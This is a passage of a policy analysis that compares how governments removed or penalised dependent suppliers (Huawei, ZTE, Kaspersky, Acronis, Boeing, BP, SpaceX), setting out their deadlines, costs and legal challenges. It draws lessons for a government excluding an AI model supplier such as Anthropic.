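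The first estimates were far too low. Congress authorised $1 billion in early 2020 and provided $1.9 billion at the end of that year. After reviewing the applications, the FCC approved costs of $4.98 billion, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), which left a shortfall of $3.08 billion. In July 2022 the FCC approved the applications anyway and allotted each carrier about 39.5% of its costs.

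Under the original rules, a carrier had a year from approval to obtain its first payment and another year to finish, according to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). Without extensions, the last carriers would have had to finish around the middle of 2024. Many could not finish with only two-fifths of the money they needed. In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, which it did in March 2025. On May 8, 2025, the FCC made a first payment from the new money and gave carriers one more year.

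The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 with help from a spectrum auction that drew $3.572 billion in winning bids (FCC, 2026). The public still paid, because the government could otherwise have spent the auction revenue on something else.

By mid-June 2026, five weeks after the new deadline, carriers had certified 53 of 126 projects as complete, or 42%. Only 13 had been complete in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026), so the deadline seems to have sped up the work. Most of the rest received extensions. The FCC granted 26 in May and four more in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026). Most of these carriers had until November 8, but the FCC gave some until December 2026 or until February or March 2027, according to its *Streamlined Resolution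 of Requests Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement* (2026). Level 3 Communications, whose applications the FCC had at first rejected for lack of funds, has until May 27, 2027, and will get back less than 30% of its approved costs.

The 42% figure is a rough measure because it counts applications, and one Colorado company, Viaero Wireless, filed 22 of them. It also understates the security gain, because a project counts as complete only when the new network is ready. Nemont, a telephone cooperative, had removed and disposed of all its Chinese equipment by the spring of 2026 but needed until November to finish replacing it.

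A certificate also does not prove that equipment was removed. A provider serving Utah admitted it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its old equipment and agreed to pay $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against another company for refusing to let inspectors in.

### Why the work ran late after the money arrived

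By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims, less than the $1.9 billion Congress originally provided. The funding shortfall still mattered, because claims come after the work, and a carrier sure of only 39.5% of its costs could hardly sign contracts for a whole network. But money was not the only obstacle. In the spring of 2026, a year after the program was fully funded, about 35% of the carriers filing updates reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. About 15% reported a shortage of workers, about 15% bad weather, and 11% problems with permits or site access.

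The lack of a single part or crew caused long delays. Viaero told the FCC that a crew could not start on a tower until every part had reached the site, so one late component could hold up several towers. It was waiting for power distribution units, which were scarce because data centres needed them too. Country Wireless, in northern Wisconsin, had five towers left, all belonging to an owner that admits only crews it has certified, and the crew it had booked withdrew.

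Some of the delay came from waiting on other organisations rather than from work on towers. Gogo, which provides internet service to aircraft, cannot run its old and new networks at the same time, so it has to switch the whole country at once. Before that it needs software from its vendor, flight tests and approval from the aviation regulator, and the software was many months late. Copper Valley Wireless in Alaska had removed all its Chinese equipment and finished its towers. Its last task was to connect two gateways to systems run by two other organisations, which it could not do alone.

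The worked example covered one agency changing suppliers alone. Switching costs more when an order applies to a whole industry, because every customer competes for the same substitutes and specialists at once. Carriers complained to the FCC about this competition and about prices that had risen since they filed their estimates. If a government estimates its switching cost from a single pilot project, the estimate will probably be too low.

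### Britain's 2027 deadline

In January 2020 the British government decided to allow Huawei a limited role in the country's telecom networks. It barred the company from the core of the network, where the main switching and control functions are, and limited it to 35% of the access network, which connects users through masts and local lines. Operators had until January 28, 2023 to comply.

Six months later the British government reversed its decision, largely because of an American rule. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department had restricted foreign factories from using American technology to make chips for Huawei. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and that the centre could no longer vouch for the products' security. On July 14, 2020, the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from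 the end of that year and ordered operators to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

Five days before the July decision, BT and Vodafone told a parliamentary hearing that they needed at least five years, preferably seven, and that a three-year deadline would cause loss of service. The government gave them nearly seven and a half years. It estimated that its January and July decisions together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion, which the operators would pay.

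The companies' cost estimates varied with what they were asked. Vodafone cited a cost in the low billions at the hearing. BT had estimated that the January restrictions would cost it £500 million over five years, and after the July decision it said it could absorb the full removal within the same sum. These figures cover different companies and timetables, so they don't prove that anyone exaggerated, but an operator has an incentive to give a high figure before a decision and to assure investors afterwards that the cost is manageable.

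When the government issued binding directions to 35 operators in October 2022, it moved the deadline for core networks from January 28 to December 31, 2023. Some operators had warned that meeting the original date would lead to outages because of the pandemic and supply problems. BT then missed the new date for a small part of its traffic. The 2027 deadline for 5G did not change.

Britain agreed to keep using, for more than seven years, equipment it had called a security risk. Few people concluded that the risk was a pretence, and the government had a consistent explanation: it excluded Huawei from the most sensitive parts of the network first and judged that removing the rest too quickly would endanger the network. A long phase-out is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, though it does show that the government doesn't consider the danger immediate.

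### Germany and the European Union

Germany negotiated with its mobile operators, whereas Britain had given orders to its own. In July 2024 the German interior ministry announced contracts with the country's three established operators, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica. The operators agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026, and to replace the two suppliers' software for critical management functions in their access and transport networks by the end of 2029.

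Under the agreement, antennas and other radio hardware can stay if another company's software manages them. This lowers the cost of switching considerably, since the radio equipment is spread over tens of thousands of sites. Germany will therefore meet its deadlines with a great deal of Huawei equipment still in use, which critics regard as a failure to deal with the risk. The ministry thought the network's core and management software deserved priority because control over the network lies there.

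In January 2020, EU member states agreed on non-binding recommendations for 5G security, including restrictions on high-risk suppliers. By June 2023, only ten of the 27 states had used their powers to restrict or exclude such suppliers, by the European Commission's count. In January 2026, the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would make removal compulsory. Once the EU published a list of high-risk suppliers, mobile operators would have 36 months to phase out key components from those suppliers. Timetables for fixed and satellite networks would follow.

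The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal, and some of those states chose slower or narrower removals for themselves. Its 36-month timeline is close to the three years that BT and Vodafone called unworkable in 2020, although European operators have had much longer to prepare.

### Deadlines and costs side by side

| Measure | First deadline | Actual or current date | Cost | Who pays | Main exceptions |
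|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US temporary licence for Huawei | August 19, 2019 | Lapsed August 13, 2020 | No separate figure | Carriers | Cybersecurity work, permanently |
| Section 889, agency purchases | August 13, 2019 | Took effect on time | No separate figure | Agencies | Roaming and similar services; waivers |
| Section 889, contractors' own use | August 13, 2020 | Took effect on time | Over $10 billion expected in first year | Contractors, partly passed on to agencies | As above |
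| US rip and replace | About mid-2024 | May 8, 2026, then November 8 for most; some in 2027 | $4.98 billion approved | Federal government, for most carriers | Six-month extensions |
| UK core networks | January 28, 2023 | December 31, 2023; BT slightly late | Part of the UK total below | Operators | None of note |
| UK 5G networks | End of 2027 | Same | Up to £2 billion | Operators | Older 2G to 4G equipment |
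| German 5G core networks | End of 2026 | Due this month | No official total | Operators | None of note |
| German 5G management systems | End of 2029 | Same | No official total | Operators | Antennas and radio hardware |
| EU proposal, mobile networks | 36 months after listing | Proposed January 2026 | Depends on the list | Operators | Components not classed as key |
| US denial order against ZTE | Seven years from April 2018 | Lifted July 13, 2018 | $1 billion, plus $400 million in escrow | ZTE | Brief licence in July 2018 |

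Most of the deadlines that were met applied to new purchases. Removing installed equipment took longer, and narrower orders made it easier to set a date that operators could meet. No government abandoned a removal altogether, which suggests that a determined state can exclude a supplier it depends on, but the record gives no reason to rely on the first deadline or budget it announces.

### ZTE in 2018: a supplier that depended on the state

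In the cases above, the state's own carriers depended on the supplier, but when the United States cut ZTE off from American parts in 2018, it was ZTE that depended on them. ZTE had pleaded guilty in 2017 to shipping American equipment to Iran and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, $300 million of them suspended. The Commerce Department also suspended a seven-year denial order, which would bar ZTE from receiving American exports, on condition that the company kept its promises. ZTE then falsely told the department that it had disciplined the employees involved, and the department activated the order on April 15, 2018.

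ZTE relied on American chips and software for much of what it made. On May 9, 24 days after the order, it told investors that its major operating activities had ceased.

In the bargaining model, the supplier's loss, L, was close to the value of the whole company, while the American government's switching cost, C, was small. American component makers lost a customer, and some carriers lost a supplier of cheap phones, but no federal agency had to rebuild anything. The threat was credible and effective. ZTE had still broken its promises, perhaps because it did not expect the department to find out. Even an overwhelming threat may therefore fail to deter a company that thinks it can hide its conduct.

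On May 13 President Trump wrote that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", and a day later he linked the matter to trade talks with China. In June the Commerce Department announced a settlement that required ZTE to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior management within 30 days, and pay for a compliance team that the department would choose. The department lifted the order on July 13, 89 days into its seven-year term, but kept a new, suspended ten-year order that it could activate against the company.

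The order extracted concessions very effectively. Few companies have ever given a foreign government that much control over their management. But the order had begun as a punishment for lying to investigators, and the president treated it as something he could trade for other things he wanted. It is unclear what China gave in return, if anything.

When a leader may trade a threat away, the target has a reason to hold out and look for someone who can approach the leader if it expects relief in return for little. But it also knows that the exclusion can end, so it has a reason to offer a concession. ZTE could see that yielding would save it from the denial order, though not necessarily from other restrictions.

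The settlement did not stop Congress from acting against ZTE. The Senate voted in June to restore the penalties. The final bill dropped that provision but included Section 889, which shut ZTE out of American government business. The president signed it on August 13, exactly a month after ZTE regained access to American parts under the settlement. A supplier negotiating with the executive branch has to consider whether the legislature will uphold the deal.

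Trump suggested a similar exchange for Huawei in May 2019, a week after the listing, when he said that the company might form part of a trade deal. The agreement that the two countries signed in January 2020 left the listing in place. Huawei was also harder to hurt. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed chips, and the company had time to stockpile because the original listing did not cover many chips that foreign factories made with American technology. The Commerce Department restricted these in May 2020, then widened the rule in August after commenters pointed out ways around it. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, but the company survived and had recovered most of the loss by 2024. The 15 months between the listing and the wider rule reduced Huawei's loss, much as a phase-out period would have.

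### Differences between phone networks and AI models

Most of the American delays came from physical work, which had to wait for steel towers, the end of an Alaskan winter or permits to build on federal land. An agency that stops using an AI model does not face these waits, so the seven years since Huawei's listing are a poor guide to how long it would need. Gogo and Copper Valley are better comparisons because their remaining work was largely software, testing, certification and coordination with other organisations. That work still took months longer than they had planned.

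Hardware also gives its owner some protection that a hosted service does not. A Huawei base station keeps working after the company loses the right to support it, which is how rural carriers kept their networks running beyond August 2020. An agency that uses a model on the supplier's servers loses it when access ends. The copies of Claude that the military had already deployed were more like the base station, because Anthropic could not switch them off.

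Huawei and ZTE were foreign companies with few defenders in Western politics. Most pleas for delay came from their customers, who also wanted money but generally accepted that the equipment should go. A domestic AI company has employees, investors and legislators on its side, and it can claim constitutional protections that are harder for a foreign firm to use. Excluding it is therefore likely to be harder politically, however hard it is technically. But the government threatening it has power over its whole business, while Huawei could fall back on the Chinese market.

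Governments also had a different motive for excluding Huawei than they would in a dispute over contract terms. They feared that China could compel Huawei to help it spy, and no promise from Huawei could remove that fear, so threatening to exclude the company could not win a useful concession. Huawei had let British officials inspect its products since 2010 and offered to sign "no-spy" agreements, but neither changed the outcome. In a contract dispute, the state would prefer to keep the product if the supplier gave way, so it might be less willing to spend billions on replacing it than governments were with Huawei.

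## Case histories: removing Kaspersky software

Kaspersky is a closer precedent than Huawei for removing a language model, because a government can remove antivirus software from its computers without new towers or building permits. Kaspersky Lab, based in Moscow, was one of the world's largest cybersecurity companies when American officials turned against it in 2017. They feared that Russian intelligence services could compel the company to help them spy, and an antivirus program can read almost everything on the computer it protects.

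### From a directive to a statute

The General Services Administration took Kaspersky off its government-wide contracts in July 2017, which made new purchases harder but left installed copies in place. On September 13 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove those too. The order, *BOD 17-01* from the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, required agencies to identify Kaspersky-branded products on their systems within 30 days of its issue, submit a removal plan within 60 days, and begin removal within 90 days. It set no deadline for finishing, but agencies had to report every 30 days until they had removed everything.

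The department could still call off the removal if it received new information, and it gave Kaspersky until November 10 to respond. The company denied having ties to any government. In October, according to Fortune (2017), it offered to let independent parties inspect its source code and future updates. Jeanette Manfra, a senior cybersecurity official at Homeland Security, told Congress that a code review would not be enough, and the department made the directive final in December.

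A few days later President Trump signed a broader ban, Section 1634 of the defence authorisation act for 2018. From October 1, 2018, no part of the federal government could use hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part". The directive had exempted national security systems and Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, but the statute covered both. In June 2018 the Pentagon, the General Services Administration and NASA wrote the ban into the federal procurement rules (National Security Archive, 2018).

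### What the agencies found

By mid-November 2017, 96 of 102 agencies had reported to Homeland Security, and about 15% of those, or roughly 14, had found Kaspersky products. Manfra gave these figures at a hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (*Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity*, 2018). The six agencies that had not reported were very small, some with only six to ten staff, and lacked the tools to search. Manfra believed most copies had come bundled with other purchases, such as new computers, so many agencies had not knowingly chosen the product.

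The 15% figure is a share of agencies rather than machines, so an agency with one affected laptop counts as much as one that ran Kaspersky everywhere. Agencies had to tell Homeland Security how many affected machines they found, but Manfra gave no total. The Pentagon and NASA, both large users of technology, had little or nothing to remove. The Pentagon had licences for McAfee and Symantec products, and its search found no Kaspersky products. NASA had used Symantec as its standard since 2010. Since 2013 it had found a few machines with Kaspersky preinstalled, but none remained by October 2017.

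Use was low partly because some agencies had already acted. Manfra first heard of concerns about Kaspersky around 2014. Agencies that received classified briefings, including her own, had since tried to remove the software, while civilian agencies without such briefings were slower. The directive came after about three years of quieter work, which had made it easier to enforce.

An agency that reported finding no Kaspersky software could still have missed some. In November 2013, staff of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology asked NASA whether it used Kaspersky software. NASA asked its centres, checked its purchasing records and found no sign of it. Better scanning tools later found copies that the first search had missed, according to NASA's written answers to the committee.

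### Code inside other companies' products

Kaspersky also licensed its code to other companies, which could build it into their own products or sell it under their own names (white-labelling). A member of the House committee cited reports that some products from Cisco, Juniper and Microsoft contained Kaspersky components. An agency could own a product containing Kaspersky code without knowing it.

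The committee asked three departments how much embedded Kaspersky code they had. NASA answered that its scans had found none. The Pentagon was still gathering the information and had not asked its contractors, although in September 2017 it had told contractors with classified systems to remove all Kaspersky software and hardware from those systems. Homeland Security said its directive did not cover embedded code, and cited Kaspersky's lawsuit as a reason not to answer questions about contractors.

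In May 2018, less than five months before the statutory deadline, contractors were still searching for Kaspersky software. The Washington Times (2018) reported Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen as saying that many outside providers "weren't even aware that they had Kaspersky on their systems", though she called the overall removal "pretty advanced". The Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Can't Get Controversial Kaspersky Lab Software Off Its Networks* described Kaspersky code inside routers, firewalls and other hardware, and quoted an unnamed official who expected the work to take "way longer than a year".

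That official was probably right. Forbes' *Kaspersky Software Lingers On Sensitive Government Systems 2 Years After U.S. Ban* reported that researchers had found traffic between government networks and servers that Kaspersky controlled. The researchers thought most of it came from products containing Kaspersky code, though some employees might have installed the software themselves. Such traffic shows that something on a network is contacting Kaspersky, but it doesn't identify the product. Embedded code that never contacts the company produces no such traffic.

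Even an ordinary installed copy could be hard to remove completely. Troy Newman, president of the cybersecurity firm Cyber5, told the committee that uninstalling the program might leave parts of it behind. He recommended replacing the hard drive of every affected computer, which he thought might cost less than a thorough clean-up. NASA's chief information officer said that whether to replace the drive depended on the machine. Replacing a computer's hard drive would not remove code in a router.

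### Why the government could afford to carry out the ban

Kaspersky-branded programs were easy for the government to replace. Rival products were on sale and already running in some of the largest agencies, and only about one reporting agency in seven had anything to replace. Antivirus software runs in the background, and an administrator can replace it without changing the documents, databases and other programs on the computer. Some agencies may have had more difficulty because they relied on Kaspersky for other functions, such as spam filtering or encryption, and the directive required agencies to list any that removal would affect.

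Embedded code was harder to remove, since an agency might have to replace a whole firewall to remove one component. The directive did not cover that code, which is a large part of why agencies could comply so quickly. The law Congress passed did cover it, and enforcement fell behind. A government can therefore credibly threaten to remove a supplier's own products even when it cannot credibly threaten to remove all of the supplier's code.

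The ease of the work is better documented than its cost. Agencies had to include licences, maintenance and replacement in their plans, but the officials who testified in November 2017 gave no total. NASA had no record of ever buying Kaspersky software separately, so its expense was probably staff time. The official who spoke to The Daily Beast said that Congress had provided no money to replace devices with embedded code and that agencies had no room in their budgets. Congress did eventually pay for the removal of telecom equipment.

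Like Huawei, Kaspersky could not end the dispute by making concessions. It offered inspections and later announced new data centres in Switzerland, but it remained subject to Russian law.

### The claim of punishment without trial

Kaspersky sued over the directive in December 2017 and over the statute in February 2018. It argued that the statute was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. In its complaint, Kaspersky said that no court had ever found against it and that Homeland Security officials had admitted having no conclusive evidence that it had helped anyone breach a government system. It also argued that Congress had deliberately branded it disloyal.

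The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company on November 30, 2018, in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Tatel, 2018). The court accepted that the statute singled Kaspersky out, which the government had conceded, so the dispute was over whether the ban was a punishment. The most important test was whether the burden on Kaspersky was so far out of proportion to the stated purpose that the purpose must be a pretext. The court thought the burden was not that disproportionate, since Congress had heard experts warn that Russia could use the software with or without the company's help and did not have to wait for proof of harm.

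Kaspersky suggested milder measures, such as an expiry date or the ordinary debarment process. The court replied that debarment would also have blocked the company's future federal sales, but would have left the installed software in place. It also rejected a comparison with laws that had barred former Confederates and communists from certain jobs, partly because a company doesn't suffer from disgrace as a person does. Kaspersky's only evidence of an intent to punish was a few remarks by one senator, which the court read as concern for security. The court concluded that the ban was "no more than a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere".

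The court dismissed the challenge to the directive for a different reason, without deciding whether the directive was lawful. The statute prohibited everything the directive prohibited and more, so cancelling the directive would not have helped Kaspersky. By passing the broader ban, Congress had in effect protected the department from judicial review.

The ruling gives only limited support to excluding a supplier by executive order. The ban on bills of attainder applies to legislatures, and an official who designates a company must also stay within the statute that grants the power. The court also stressed that the government had stopped only its own use of Kaspersky software and that everyone else could still buy it. That would not have been true under the wider ban on dealings with Anthropic that Hegseth announced in 2026.

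### The 2024 ban on sales and updates

In 2024 the Commerce Department took away the freedom that the court had stressed. Starting July 20, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) prohibited Kaspersky from making new agreements with American customers. Starting September 29, it also prohibited Kaspersky from updating those customers' existing software, and other companies from reselling its antivirus software or building it into their products. The rule exempted purely informational services, such as security training.

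This decision took much longer than the 2017 directive. The Justice Department asked for a review in August 2021, and Commerce sent Kaspersky its preliminary findings in October 2023. The company then proposed technical safeguards and changes to its American operations and staffing. Commerce rejected them all because employees in Russia would still have access to the systems, and because a company can rewrite its internal rules at any time.

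Commerce did not penalise people who kept using the software, but it warned them in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) that they did so at their own risk. It allowed updates to continue for 101 days after the announcement so that users could find alternatives. Antivirus software that no longer receives updates soon fails to recognise new threats, so the government could push users to switch without finding them. Kaspersky decided that its American business was no longer viable and said it would begin closing the business on July 20, according to International Trade Insights (2024).

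In September 2024 Kaspersky moved many of its American customers to UltraAV, an antivirus product from the American company Pango. On many Windows computers, Kaspersky's software removed itself and installed UltraAV without asking the user. Kaspersky said it wanted to avoid a gap in protection. The handover showed how easily a user can change antivirus products, but also how much control Kaspersky had over its customers' computers, which had already worried officials.

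### Acronis and the first FASCSA order

Congress passed FASCSA a year after the Kaspersky ban to give officials a standing procedure for such cases. The Director of National Intelligence issued the first published order, against Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software. Crowell's *Off the Supply Chain* (2025) reproduces the government's official list of orders as of September 19, 2025, which confirms the order. According to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, the order bars new purchases and also requires the removal of Acronis products from systems that hold the most sensitive intelligence.

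The government posted the order on September 15, but its "active date" was July 11, according to Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025), so contractors had no public notice until two months after it nominally began. The order also had effects beyond the intelligence agencies. Crowell notes that within days the General Services Administration said it was removing Acronis products from its own contracts, which civilian agencies also use. There is no public sign that officials had demanded anything of Acronis first, so the case can't show whether a threat would have worked.

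### How far a language model resembles antivirus software

Antivirus software and language models both depend on a supplier that can keep changing them. Kaspersky could alter its threat indicators daily, and a company that hosts a language model can replace or withdraw it without touching the customer's computers. But losing updates hurts antivirus customers more, because their software loses much of its value within weeks, while a deployed copy of a model, like those the military had of Claude, only gradually falls behind newer ones.

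Antivirus software runs at the core of the operating system, with access to everything on the machine. A language model that only answers questions has access only to what its users give it. A model working as an agent may also be able to read files, run commands and send messages with the user's permissions. That is usually less access than Kaspersky had, but enough to leak secrets or do serious damage.

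An embedded AI model may be even harder to find than Kaspersky's code. Homeland Security could look for Kaspersky files on agency computers and for traffic to Kaspersky's servers. If a contractor's product uses a model through a cloud company's platform, the agency's computers hold no copy of the model, and their traffic may go only to the contractor or the cloud company.

Antivirus programs and language models differ most in how people use them. Staff seldom notice which antivirus program they have, and it does much the same job whoever makes it, so Kaspersky's customers could find a different one installed overnight and carry on working. Staff who use a language model learn what it does well and write instructions to suit it, and programmers build tools that expect its answers in a certain form. If an agency's model changed overnight, the agency would have to check whether every tool built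 on it still worked.

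## Case histories: penalties on domestic suppliers the state needed

Huawei and Kaspersky were foreign companies, and the main obstacle to excluding them was the cost of replacing their products. A domestic company that does essential work is harder to penalise, because the government may have no replacement and the penalty also hurts the country's own industry. American agencies have still suspended such companies, usually for misconduct, under rules that let the agencies keep buying essential goods and services.

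### The exception for suppliers an agency needs

Under Subpart 9.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an agency may not give a suspended or debarred company a new contract, extend its existing contract or add work to that contract unless the agency's head finds a "compelling reason" to do so.

The Pentagon's supplement to the regulation, *209.405 Effect of listing*, gives four examples of compelling reasons to deal with a listed company: no other company can supply the product, the need is urgent, national defence requires the business to continue, or the company has already settled the same misconduct with the agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's test, in *2009.405 Effect of listing*, looks stricter. It is met only if refusing to deal with the company would both seriously harm the commission's programmes and prevent it from carrying out its mission.

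The regulation allows suspension only to protect the government, not to punish the company. A waiver fits that purpose if refusing to buy would harm the government more than buying would.

Agencies seem to grant few waivers, though the evidence is old. *Federal Procurement* (2005), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers six agencies that suspended 262 parties and debarred 590 in fiscal 2004. Those agencies granted waivers for only five excluded parties that year. They also signed 38 administrative agreements, which let a company stay eligible for contracts in return for reforms such as ethics training and outside monitoring. GAO had to ask repeatedly for complete waiver records because nobody collected them centrally.

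### Large and small contractors

Small firms made up 64% of excluded companies in fiscal 2021, 60% in 2022 and 61% in 2023, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (2025). These figures cover only excluded companies with an active government registration, of which there were 392 in 2023. Exclusion records don't include a firm's size, so officials inferred it from the firm's main industry. Whether agencies treat small firms more harshly depends on small firms' share of all registered companies, which these percentages don't measure. If that share was above 61% in 2023, agencies excluded small firms at a lower rate than larger ones that year.

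Robbins and Nguyen (2025) found in *Suspension And Debarment*, an annual study of selected agencies, that small American firms were excluded far more often than large ones. They generally counted a firm as small if it had fewer than 100 employees or annual revenue below $10 million, but relied partly on their own judgement. Robbins reports that the agencies they follow made 258 exclusions in fiscal 2025, down from 415 the year before and the fewest in the study's ten years. McAdams, Elling and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension and Debarment in Federal Contracting* that the Small Business Administration has since suspended nearly 7,000 borrowers in Minnesota and removed more than 1,000 firms, at least temporarily, from a programme for disadvantaged small businesses.

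Critics think large contractors escape exclusion because the government needs them. In 2005 Scott Amey of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wrote that none of the 43,000 people and businesses then excluded was a large contractor. His article in *Suspension and debarment* also gives the group's count of 280 cases of actual or alleged misconduct by the ten largest contractors between 1990 and 2003.

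Dependence is not the only possible explanation. A large company can dismiss the employees responsible, hire compliance lawyers and negotiate an agreement. It also has more chances to break a rule. Warnock (2012) points out in *Principled or Practical Responsibility* that many large contractors have blemished records because they employ thousands of people. Robbins and Nguyen, both former debarring officials, write that the government now often contacts a company before suspending it, and that the company may reform partly to avoid exclusion. If large companies reform in this way more often, the counts will understate how well threats work against them.

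### Boeing's launch business, 2003 to 2005

In 1998 the Air Force divided its future satellite launches between two new rocket families, Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed Martin's Atlas V, so that it would not have to rely on either one alone. Boeing won most of the launches. The Air Force later discovered that Boeing had held thousands of pages of Lockheed's confidential documents during the competition.

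On July 24, 2003, the Air Force suspended the three Boeing units that ran its launch business. It also cut Boeing's launches from 19 to 12 and raised Lockheed's from seven to 14, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF announces Boeing inquiry results* (2003). It disqualified Boeing from three further launches and planned to give those to Lockheed too. To get the suspension lifted, Boeing had to show it had reformed, which the Air Force thought could take as little as 60 to 90 days, according to Satellite Today's *Boeing Acts Fast To Repair Damage* (2003).

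Lockheed could replace Boeing on many launches but had no pad on the West Coast, where the government prefers to launch satellites into low orbits. The Air Force said it would help Lockheed build one for $220 million, but it would not be ready in time for a spy satellite due to launch in 2005 (The Seattle Times, *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension*, 2003). The Air Force also depended on Boeing's older Delta II rocket to launch GPS satellites.

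The Air Force granted waivers for these gaps. According to U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific's *AIR FORCE AWARDS FINAL EELV BUY II* (2003), it extended a Delta II contract in August 2003, and in September it bought a Delta IV launch for the spy satellite because only Boeing could do the job. A third waiver, in August 2004, covered $54 million of work to prepare four GPS launches on rockets the Air Force already owned. *Air Force grants waiver for Boeing GPS launches* (2004) reports that the Air Force had no alternative and feared the cost of delay.

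Boeing's suspension lasted 20 months, far longer than the Air Force had predicted and longer than any previous suspension of a major defence contractor. The Air Force lifted it on March 4, 2005, after Boeing accepted an outside compliance officer and repaid $1.9 million in investigation costs. Jablonski reports in *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension* that the Air Force could reinstate it if new evidence emerged.

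The Air Force also wanted Boeing back. Its acting secretary, Peter Teets, said it was "imperative that we have two proven launch systems", according to FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted*. Once the suspension ended, work resumed on a competition covering another 18 to 24 launches, so Boeing could still compete for that much larger set of contracts.

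Boeing did change its conduct, at least formally. Its chief executive apologised as soon as the Air Force announced the penalty, according to Satellite Today (2003), and Teets later said that the company had taken significant action to reform. His judgement is weaker evidence than an independent audit, because he needed a second launch provider. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $615 million and maintain an ethics programme to settle claims over Lockheed's documents and Boeing's recruitment of an Air Force procurement official, according to the Department of Justice's *Boeing to Pay United States Record $615 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2006). Both scandals began before the suspension, so the settlement does not show that the suspension failed to reform Boeing.

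### BP's fuel contracts, 2012 to 2014

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended the oil company BP and named affiliates from new federal contracts on November 28, 2012, two weeks after BP agreed to plead guilty to crimes connected with the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. The EPA's *BP Temporarily Suspended from New Contracts with the Federal Government* (2012) cites a "lack of business integrity". To end the suspension, BP had to show that the government could trust it as a contractor. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Latest Sanction Against BP Goes Beyond Gulf Spill* (2012), the EPA had been considering such action over earlier conduct since at least 2005.

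BP was a major supplier to the military, which bought $1.1 billion of fuel from it in fiscal 2012. But other companies also sell fuel, and a spokeswoman for the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys fuel for the Pentagon, told R. Jeffrey Smith of the Center for Public Integrity that the agency expected them to make offers to meet future needs. The Pentagon could therefore replace much of BP's fuel more easily than the Air Force could replace Boeing's rockets.

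The Pentagon could still buy BP's fuel during the suspension. In September 2012, two months before the suspension began, BP affiliates had won two military fuel contracts worth up to $1.37 billion, according to Convenience Store News, which cites Reuters. The suspension did not affect existing contracts, as BP stressed in a statement quoted by Petroleum News. The $1.37 billion is a maximum, so it does not show how much fuel the Pentagon actually bought. The Pentagon also got an exception for some fuel at airports, according to IRE's *BP’s U.S. Suspension Allows Airport-Fuel Exception for Pentagon*, probably because it had few other suppliers there.

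BP sued in August 2013 to have the suspension lifted. It called the EPA's decision arbitrary and said the two sides had been negotiating an agreement when the agency acted, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *BP Sues US Government Over Suspension From New Federal Contracts*. Under a March 2014 settlement, the EPA lifted the suspension, and BP dropped the suit and accepted five years of ethics, safety and governance requirements, with an independent auditor to check its compliance.

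The agreement was a real concession, but the suspension did not cause all of BP's reforms. By November 2012 the company had already reorganised and changed its leadership in response to the disaster. It also faced criminal penalties and large damages claims, which gave it other reasons to improve safety.

### The threat to SpaceX, 2025

On June 5, 2025, during a public quarrel over a budget bill, President Trump suggested that the government could save money by ending its contracts with Elon Musk's companies. Musk replied that his rocket company, SpaceX, would retire its Dragon spacecraft (Grush, McBride and Pashankar, 2025, *Trump Threat to Pull Musk Contracts Imperils US Space Ambitions*). Musk withdrew his threat the same day.

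Either threat would have hurt the side that carried it out. Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter about the dispute that Dragon was the only American craft that could take astronauts to the International Space Station and back. SpaceX had a contract worth about $5 billion to carry crews and cargo there. Retiring Dragon would have put that income at risk and given the government a much stronger reason to find another supplier.

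Officials looked into replacing SpaceX only after the president made his threat. On June 9 the General Services Administration asked agencies for "scorecards" showing each SpaceX contract's value and which competitors could do the work, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam* reports that Reuters' sources described the exercise as preparation for possible retaliation and put SpaceX's federal contracts at about $22 billion.

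The review of SpaceX's federal contracts found that the Pentagon and NASA needed most of them, and SpaceX kept those. The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Just Can't Quit Elon Musk's SpaceX* reported that only a few remained open to further scrutiny. These accounts come from unnamed officials, and the review's scorecards are not public. Futurism reported that the administration also looked for other companies to work on Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for which SpaceX had been the front-runner. The telecom bans were also easier to apply to new purchases.

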